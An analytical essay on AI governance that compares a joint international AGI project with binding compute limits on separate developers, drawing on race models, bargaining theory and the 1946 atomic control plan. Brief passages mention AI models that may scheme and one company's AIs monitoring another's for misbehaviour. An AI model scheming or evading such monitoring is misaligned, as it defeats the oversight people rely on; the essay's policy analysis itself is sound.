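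The draft treaty in MacAskill's note could make the lead last longer. Members could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4's compute, only with the project's approval and with checks that the model could not do much AI research. States that refused to join would not be bound, so MacAskill's trade is good only if the project stays ahead of them and its governors actually stop.

### When cooperation makes a race more dangerous

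Developers can share compute and still race each other. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, studied this case with Tan's model, in which two developers may rush to deploy AGI even though both expect to lose by it. In the model, sharing chips, data or discoveries makes each developer's system more valuable, so they sooner reach the point at which racing makes them deploy. Sharing doesn't move that point, so they have less time for safety research before deployment, and expected damage rises.

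Suppose three years of safety research give a 70% chance that an AGI is safe. In Kapelko's formula, each additional year of research helps less than the last, and two and a half years would give a 63% chance. If a disaster does 100 units of damage, cooperation that brings AGI six months sooner raises the expected damage from 30 units to 37.

Kapelko proposes a regulator that would arrange such partnerships and charge the partners for the damage they add (a Pigouvian tax). Developers wouldn't cooperate if cooperating was worth less than the fee. The regulator would spend the fees on alignment research. In the example, that spending would have to make safety research 20% more productive to restore the 70% chance within the shorter time.

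The scheme fails if the research it pays for also makes models much more capable. Kapelko shows that arranging more partnerships would not solve this problem. Because the regulator can't force anyone to take part, it has to charge less than developers would spend on arranging a partnership themselves, yet the correct fee rises in proportion to the cost of a disaster. Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to far exceed any reasonable fee, but if the possible damage is catastrophic, developers might avoid the fee by partnering directly. The threat of exclusion from future partnerships might not stop them if they expected the race to end soon.

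This result applies to a joint project whose members keep competing to deploy, or to one with a close outside rival. It applies much less to a project without rivals, which could use its extra compute without having to deploy as soon as it could. Even so, the founders of a joint project could adopt the principle behind the fee. If pooling saves five months, they could require members to fund enough extra safety research to make up for the lost time, or to delay by five months.

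### The mandate and the money

Pooling would speed up AI most if governments asked the project to beat a rival and gave it more chips than its members already had. It would still speed up AI, by about a third in Gan's model, if the members combined their existing compute and kept using half of it for capability research. This could happen without anyone deciding to accelerate, because each team would only have to keep its old share of the budget.

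The project would slow progress if its mandate kept research compute below what a single leading developer would have used, and if its members accepted the same limit on their research outside the project. Public money could then keep the project secure and pay for safety research, so the project would not need to develop ever stronger products. If it depended on sales, it could use the chips freed from research to serve more customers, although they might eventually leave for an outside developer with better models.

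Limiting the share of compute used for research wouldn't be enough, because the same share would allow more research as the project acquired more chips. In the three-developer example, a 17% share keeps the takeoff period at 18 months. If governments then gave the project ten times one developer's compute, the same 17% would shorten the takeoff to 12 months. The founders would have to limit total research compute, or the pace of progress itself, before agreeing to buy the chips.

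## Strategic theory and diplomatic history on shared ownership and preventive attack

A joint project with a long lead could still fail if a state outside it attacked its data centres. Supporters expect that giving such a state a share would remove its reason to attack. But a share is a promise that the project may later be strong enough to break.

### Why a state might attack

War is destructive, so two rational states should nearly always be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained why they sometimes can't. States may hide their strength to get a better bargain, and so misjudge each other. But even states that know everything about each other can end up at war if one of them is rising:

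1. A rising state will soon be able to demand more, because its rival would then probably lose a war.
2. It may promise now not to use that advantage, but no court or police force can hold it to the promise.
3. The declining state therefore compares fighting today with the peace it will have to accept later.
4. If its power is about to fall far enough, compared with the cost of war, it attacks.

In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks if

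δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, and δ is the value of next year's benefits compared with this year's. The amount the declining state loses by fighting, c, is measured in years of control over everything in dispute. With δ at 0.95, a fall in its chance of victory from 50% to 40% makes it attack even if it loses eight years' worth by fighting. It accepts such a large loss because the loss happens only once while the decline in power would be permanent, and because the model lets the stronger state take everything it can without provoking a war.

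Powell (2006) argued that even when states fight over something that seems impossible to divide, the real problem is a failure of commitment. People often assume that only one state can win the AI race. If Powell is right, rivals could divide the benefits, and the obstacle is that nobody can guarantee the division.

### How a share changes the calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how a share in a joint project can change an outsider's incentive to attack it. State A leads a joint project that is about to build a dominant AI system. State B, an outsider, has influence worth 50 today and expects to be left with 10 if the project succeeds. B could attack the project's data centres, with a 60% chance of stopping the project and keeping B's influence at 50. Whether or not the attack worked, B would lose 15 through retaliation and lost trade.

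Attacking is then worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 − 15, or 19, to B, while holding back is worth 10, so B attacks. Suppose A now offers B a share that raises the value of holding back from 10 to 25, and B loses the share if it attacks.

| Situation | Value of holding back | Value of attacking | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No share | 10 | 19 | Attack |
| Guaranteed share | 25 | 19 | Hold back |
| Share that B thinks A is 50% likely to honour | 17.5 | 19 | Attack |
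| Guaranteed share, but the attack costs only 5 | 25 | 29 | Attack |
| Guaranteed share, but a 40% risk that the AI causes a disaster | 15 | 17.4 | Attack |
| No share, and the project is only 50% likely to succeed | 30 | 27 | Hold back |

B holds back only if it thinks A is at least 60% likely to honour the share. If the share were worth 40 to B, 30% confidence would be enough, so a larger share can make up for some distrust, but not for fear of a disaster that would leave B with nothing. To ease that fear, A would have to give B some influence over safety, or at least a way to check it.

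If B doubts that the project will succeed, it may not attack even if it has no share. With these numbers, it attacks only once it thinks success is more than 62.5% likely. The danger of an attack would therefore be greatest near the end of the project, when there would also be the least time to negotiate.

A merger could increase this danger. If a longer lead meant that B would be left with nothing instead of 10, attacking would be worth 15 and holding back would be worth nothing, so B's gain from attacking would rise from 9 to 15. The long lead that would let a project slow down would therefore also give outsiders a reason to attack it.

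### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two difficulties. Penalties that look large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and power may change the people who hold it.

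A state can't prove it is peaceful by making large sacrifices as gestures of goodwill. A state that secretly plans to dominate others gains even more from avoiding an attack than a peaceful one does, so it would willingly make the same sacrifices.

Patell and Guest think an escrow might work better. The United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its word. But it could wait to break its word until it got the assets back, and nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be. They therefore suggest keeping a large number of AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American developers could use the chips remotely for as long as they liked, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host at the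 same time as its original target.

They call these mechanisms speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. They are more hopeful about restraint in general, because real adversaries would be unsure whether AI can bring lasting dominance and might need reassurance only until they caught up.

The chips abroad would work differently from a promise of money, because the United States would give up some of its power in advance. In the model in *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011), two states that know each other's strength never fight if they can bargain over the sources of power as well as the benefits, however fast power is shifting. The rising state gives up some of its future strength, so its rival no longer has to trust its intentions.

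By this reasoning, a vote on deployment or physical control of some of the project's chips would deter an attack better than a share of the profits would. A kill switch in MacAskill's design gives its holder this kind of power, but China would not have one.

Chadefaux also gives two reasons why such bargains can fail. First, some capabilities can't be handed over in small amounts. A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and the same may be true of the first AI system that can automate all research. Second, benefits can also be a source of power. An AI system that makes a country richer also helps it build weapons, and a country that wants to grow quickly may refuse to give up enough growth to reassure its rivals.

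States can bargain over power without owning anything together. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, and the United States scrapped warships that would have made its navy the strongest in the world. Chadefaux's result therefore supports limits on separate developers as much as it supports a joint project.

### Does a race invite attack?

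Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state racing for dominance in AI should expect sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They say the state's project would threaten other states whether it succeeded or lost control of its AI, so those states would try to disable it. The other states might start by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally fire missiles at data centres. Burying the data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

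*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a situation in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the threat of mutual destruction that restrained nuclear powers, and predicts that it will discourage such bids. To make the situation more stable, the paper recommends agreed escalation steps, remote data centres, inspections and joint off-switches. It mentions a CERN for AI only in passing, as a less popular variant of the plan to give one project a monopoly.

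Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a related argument about an American project. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished. They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- Rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, in which case there is no race to win.
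- The project stays secret, which is unlikely given its size.
- Rivals think they have a good chance of winning, which requires a close race with no time for safety.

The last of these creates a problem for any joint project that leaves China out. If the project has a lead long enough to slow down safely, China has less hope of winning and more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides would rather hold back than race, as long as each trusts the other to do the same. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But people who favour racing think winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and in that case each side would race whatever the other did.

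Critics of deterrence by sabotage doubt that states could or would carry out the threat:

- *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. A hidden data centre could undermine it.
- Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. They might then disagree about when sabotage is justified.
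- Cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project. If they fail, only bombs and missiles are left, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless.

Rendall and colleagues still think a state might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

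The historical record suggests that covert sabotage is more likely than open attack. The United States and Israel used a computer worm against Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it. An attacker would lose little from sabotage that nobody can trace, and the example above shows that even a guaranteed share may not deter an attack when the attacker's losses would be small.

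A short forum post, *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, argues that a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight would remove the pressure to strike first. The post is probably right that states may recognise a decisive AI system only in hindsight, which would tempt them to act early. But it doesn't explain how a shared programme could form while its future members distrust each other. In 1946 governments tried to set up a similar programme for atomic energy.

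### The atomic plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired the committee's expert advisers, and Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential of them. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published in March, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control uranium mines, plants that made bomb material, and research on atomic explosives. Countries could run less dangerous facilities under licence.

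The experts rejected a system in which countries kept their own plants and inspectors checked them. The same plant could make fuel for electricity or for bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge a government's intentions. Under international ownership, any national plant of this kind would have been a violation in itself. A ban on frontier AI development outside the joint project would help inspectors in the same way, because they would only have to find an unauthorised training run, not work out its purpose.

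The Authority would also have spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government had seized those on its soil, the others would have had clear warning and similar plants of their own to seize. The seizure would have started an arms race, but that government would not have begun it with a monopoly.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, and the veto would remain. In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted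 for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks were deadlocked by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The order of the steps created a commitment problem of the kind Fearon later described. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. If the United States had then stopped cooperating, the Soviet Union would have given up its secrecy for nothing. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could check that nobody else was building any.

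Other obstacles may have mattered just as much. Most UN members sided with the United States, so Soviet leaders expected to be outvoted in the Authority. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, during the talks. Above all, Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies had obtained American designs. A government that expected to have its own bomb soon had little to gain from a share in an international monopoly, so Stalin would probably have rejected the original report too.

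The case is good evidence that shared ownership is hard to establish once one side has the weapon and the other is close behind. It provides little evidence about whether an established Authority would have prevented attacks, because nobody set one up. It also counts against the strongest predictions of preventive war. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and knew that it would end. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive strike on the Soviet Union, but the United States never launched one.

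### Coal and steel after the war

Shared control of dangerous industries worked better in Western Europe. In May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority. Both industries were essential for making weapons, and he wanted to make war between the two countries "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to set up the European Coal and Steel Community.

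Chadefaux treats the European Coal and Steel Community as a bargain over the sources of power. Its High Authority could fine companies that broke the rules, but it could not force a government to obey. Its monitoring would have given the other members early warning of rearmament, and because the rules were precise, any lasting violation would have looked deliberate. West Germany could still grow richer under the Community, whereas the Treaty of Versailles had held back Germany's economy.

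However, the Community was founded after the Allies had defeated, occupied and disarmed Germany, and American, British and French troops were still there. The United States had also promised to defend Western Europe. France therefore didn't have to rely on the Community for its safety. West Germany had a strong reason to join, because the Community replaced Allied controls on its industry with rules that applied equally to every member. When the same six governments tried to merge their armies, the French parliament rejected the plan in 1954.

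The Community's mines and steelworks also kept their owners and continued to compete, so the closest equivalent for AI would be separate developers under a common regulator rather than a merged project. The case suggests that sharing control can strengthen an existing peace, but it is weak evidence that rivals as distrustful as the United States and China could create peace this way.

### What a stake needs in order to deter

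**Members must keep their share after the project succeeds.** Britain was a junior partner in the Manhattan Project. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries decided to end it. The agreement was secret, and few members of Congress knew of it when Congress passed a 1946 law that ended most of the sharing. Britain lost most of its access about a year after the first bomb test, even though the two countries were close allies. An AI project should therefore publish its members' rights, write them into national law and back them with something the members physically control, such as chips on their own soil.

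**No host can seize the project.** Spreading AI data centres among the members would be a modern version of the 1946 plan, but a government that seized a data centre could run the model at once, whereas one that seized an atomic plant would still have had to make bombs. The project could encrypt its models so that they run only with keys from several members, and keep each country's share of the chips too small to dominate the others. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a project that took over existing data centres would probably leave the US government able to seize most of its computing power.

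**Members can see inside the project.** A member that learns about progress only from official reports can't tell whether the project is keeping its promises. Each member would need its own technical staff in the project, with access to training plans, safety tests and records of how the models are used. These staff could also reassure their government about the risk of a disaster, which a share of the profits can't do. But the same access would let a suspicious member work out when and where to attack.

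**Excluded states must also gain.** An outsider will compare the project's offer with what it could gain from sabotage or a secret programme. The promises to outsiders that MacAskill proposes are a start, but they depend on the project's goodwill. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think preventive war is especially plausible when a rival can't credibly commit to not dominating others. Holding chips as security, or having a right to inspect the project and join later on known terms, might convince an outsider more easily than promises.

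### When a member leaves

Members of a joint project also share the knowledge it produces. British scientists took home much of what they had learned in the Manhattan Project, which helped Britain build its own bomb after the United States had shut it out, and Britain tested that bomb in October 1952. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the American bomb's design to the Soviet Union, so the partnership also helped a country that had never belonged to it.

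AI makes this problem worse. Even with its wartime knowledge, Britain needed years to build reactors and make plutonium. A country that left an AI project with a copy of its best model would need only enough chips to run it.

The project could let members use its models without giving them copies, and divide sensitive research so that no national team knew all of it. But these precautions would make it harder for members to check what the project was doing. Spreading the data centres across member countries involves a similar trade-off, because the chips that protect a country from being cheated would also let it continue the work alone. A member with few chips would gain little by leaving, but it would also have little protection if the project broke its promises.

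The experts of 1946 accepted this danger. If their system had collapsed, several countries would have entered an arms race on roughly equal terms, which the experts considered safer than a monopoly by one country. A collapsed AI project could also leave its former members evenly matched, but each would start with a much more powerful model than it could have built alone. A country that would otherwise have been two years behind could start level with the leader, so no country would have a lead it could use to take more time on safety.

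## Expert comparisons of a merger with binding limits on separate developers

Rival states that can't safely share a project could keep their developers separate and limit how fast they all go. In Gan's model, such a common limit works as well as a merger, but only because everyone obeys it. Several recent plans describe how governments might enforce a limit. The most detailed plan rejects a single joint project, and two others include a joint project as a possible later stage.

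### Several companies under one ceiling

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the deal would work:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
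2. They trace about 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by finding large data centres and checking sales records.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect.
4. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models, but only up to a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.
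5. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of top human experts, and use those models to work on alignment.

Each country would regulate its own companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that companies would also have to publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Rivals could then catch up with the leader, which would remove much of the prize for arriving first, as open publication does in Gan's model.

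Kokotajlo favours keeping several companies mainly to prevent a concentration of power. He argues that if AI eventually runs most of the economy and the armed forces, whoever controls the only advanced AI will control almost everything, and could choose the AI's values in secret. Hadshar and Davidson opposed a single Western project largely for the same reason in their note for Forethought. Separate companies would also help with safety, because one company's AIs could watch for misbehaviour by another's.

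However, Plan A distributes AI models more widely than decision-making power. Alexander describes countries other than the United States and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". A critic also doubts, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, that democracies other than the United States would have any real say. MacAskill's joint project would give its smaller founders votes and a kill switch, so in this respect a merger could share power more widely than Plan A.

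A government might also merge companies in order to race. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A common limit carries less of this risk because its purpose is to slow developers down.

### A joint project as a later stage

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a much stricter deal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same provisional threshold as MAGIC's, and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites.

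The coalition would also ban some research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now could match a run that uses 81 times as much compute today.

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting it could include a long record of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a global AI project that proceeds cautiously under monitoring. The joint project would therefore begin only after governments were able to stop all other developers.

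*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined this last condition. A single project could balance development against safety without fear of competitors, and its members could keep restricting it. But founding one would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and the project might become more powerful than any single member state. If the agreement required a particular country to join before the limits could end, that country could keep them in force by refusing to join.

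Finke also points out that the project would still have to decide when stronger AI was safe to build. He rates the project's creation as easy to verify but only a moderately accurate sign that the danger has passed. He instead recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. Countries could withdraw with four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre.

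Neither paper discusses one advantage of setting the limit before founding the project. If governments founded an exclusive project first, they would be asking outsiders to stop while the project pulled ahead, which is when outsiders would have most reason to attack or cheat. If a limit were already in place, nobody would be pulling ahead when the project began.

### Voluntary audits and weaker limits

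On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to ensure they work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed.

In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race. Three developers would still put half their compute into capability research, because each would gain as much as before from arriving early. Audits could reduce the risk by making developers more careful, and Congress could make the audits compulsory, but each developer would still choose its own speed.

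This result follows from Gan's assumption that audits affect only safety work, but an auditor who could block a training run would in effect set a speed limit. Gan also doesn't measure how well audits work, so his model can't show how much risk the accord would remove.

A weak speed limit would not achieve much either. The table shows the results of Gan's model when three developers all obey the same limit on capability research. The takeoff lengths follow from his formula for arrival dates.

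| Research share | Takeoff period, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no limit) | 18 | 75% |
| 25% | 22 | 66% |
| 10% | 28 | 52% |
| 5% | 33 | 40% |
| 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

If only one of the three kept to 10%, the risk would fall to 68% instead of 52%. Kokotajlo suggests the United States might begin by requiring companies to use 80% of their compute for customers, leaving 20% for research and development. By Gan's formula, that would lengthen the takeoff period by five or six months. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. A common limit could therefore start in one country without a treaty.

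A limit could also apply to what models can do rather than how much compute goes into research. Finke mentions systems that can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks without human help. He notes that companies' own safety policies already work similarly, but that nobody has yet defined capability levels that developers couldn't game.

How much such limits would slow the race depends on whether companies may pass them separately or only together. If each company could proceed as soon as its own safeguards were ready, the first to be ready would gain a lead. That would reward safety work, but it would also tempt companies to exaggerate how safe their models were. Plan A avoids this by raising the limits for everyone at once.

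### Merger, common limit and audits compared

The table compares an exclusive project, a binding common limit and voluntary audits like those in the accord.

| | Exclusive project | Common limit | Voluntary audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for arriving first | Removed among members if they share the gains | Mostly removed while everyone obeys | Left in place |
| Verification | Inspectors look for any frontier training outside the project; members also check the project itself | Inspectors look for hidden chips and check what every developer does with its declared ones | Easiest to arrange, but auditors don't check speed |
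| Pooling of safety work | Fullest, including access to unreleased models | Shared findings if the rules require publication; staff and chips stay separate | Mainly shared standards |
| If a member defects | It may take knowledge, a model or a data centre with it | It already has its own staff and chips, so it can speed up at once | It faces no penalty under the accord |

Gan doesn't calculate what a developer would gain by cheating, but we can estimate it from his formula. Suppose three developers obey a 10% limit for a year, and then one secretly raises its research share to 50%. If nobody notices, it finishes the takeoff period seven months before the others. If inspectors notice after three months and all three then race, it finishes only about one month ahead. Quick detection therefore removes most of the reward for cheating, but it doesn't preserve the slowdown, since everyone would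 finish at least six months earlier than under the limit.

A collapse after several years could be worse than no deal, because developers would restart the race with far more chips. Kokotajlo thinks they might have 10 or even 100 times as many. Under Plan A, the two countries would therefore destroy the computing power they had added since the deal if it collapsed. Each might give its rival a kill switch, or build its new data centres in a third country, where the rival could destroy them with less risk of war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

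A joint project would need a similar plan, since its members could also fight over the chips it accumulated. Either way, governments would need to agree on what counts as a breach. The critic of Plan A argues that nuclear deterrence would work much less well if the only evidence of a launch were a divided expert panel's judgment that one had probably happened. Evidence that a country is secretly building stronger AI may be just as disputed.

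### What a single decision-maker would add

A merger would help most with decisions that are hard to turn into rules. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader imagined an Indian company improving its models with a new training method. The Indian regulator approves the method, and the company publishes too little for anyone to understand it fully. European and American companies copy it anyway. A month later, tests suggest the method may make models more likely to scheme, and the American president has to persuade every other government to reverse it.

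The reader doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than half this way. The managers of a single project could stop using the method while they investigated. They might decide not to, but they wouldn't have to persuade several governments and a dozen companies first.

A single project could also keep dangerous discoveries secret. Under Plan A, companies would publish their research methods, so a covert programme could read them too. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because a covert programme would have far fewer chips, and it wants regulators to slow algorithmic progress. One of Plan A's authors has conceded that publication alone would not slow that progress enough.

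These advantages apply only among members. To stop outsiders, an exclusive project would need almost everything a common limit needs: control over new chips, a record of existing ones, inspections, and penalties for states that refuse to cooperate. Finke assumes that everyone else would remain restricted after a global project began.

An exclusive project might make inspections somewhat simpler, as the 1946 atomic plan was meant to, because inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether each permitted run stayed below a ceiling. But other companies would presumably still run existing models for customers, so inspectors would need to confirm that data centres weren't secretly using the same chips for training. Scher and colleagues expect this to require continuous physical access at first.

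Governments that could ban frontier development outside a joint project could probably enforce a common limit on separate developers too. A merger would be worth its extra dangers only if faster decisions, secrecy or pooled research made a large difference. A merger without a ban would be easier to start, but it would leave outsiders free to race.

### How much weight the plans can bear

None of these plans works out a merger and a common limit in equal detail. Alexander explains that Plan A also assumes the American government makes good decisions throughout, while other countries follow their own interests. The plan can therefore show what a wise government might try, but not whether a real one would try it. Plan A puts the chance that governments will adopt something like it at between 5% and 20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if they do. Lawfare reports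 that he has already changed his estimate of the chance of adoption.

The experts' agreement also counts for less because they rely on one another. Finke builds on the draft by Scher and colleagues and thanks Scher for his comments. Gan's model takes its 75% risk of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project, so it doesn't independently support that group's plan. All of them take the danger from superintelligence seriously. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that the loudest objection to Plan A is that superintelligence isn't coming soon. If that is right, neither a merger nor a strict limit is urgent.

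Detailed plans are more useful for finding problems than for estimating the odds of success. The AI Futures Project's scenario shows why a slowdown needs rules for what happens if it collapses, and Finke's paper shows how one country could prevent an exit from it. Neither can establish that governments would follow such rules under pressure.

Trial inspections would provide better evidence. A METR employee writes in *total research transparency would be nice* that companies and governments will probably accept only a more limited system of outside audits, which METR is working to develop. If auditors could reliably measure how much compute each company spends on research, governments could enforce a common limit without merging the companies. The case for a merger would be stronger if companies could easily disguise research as work for customers.
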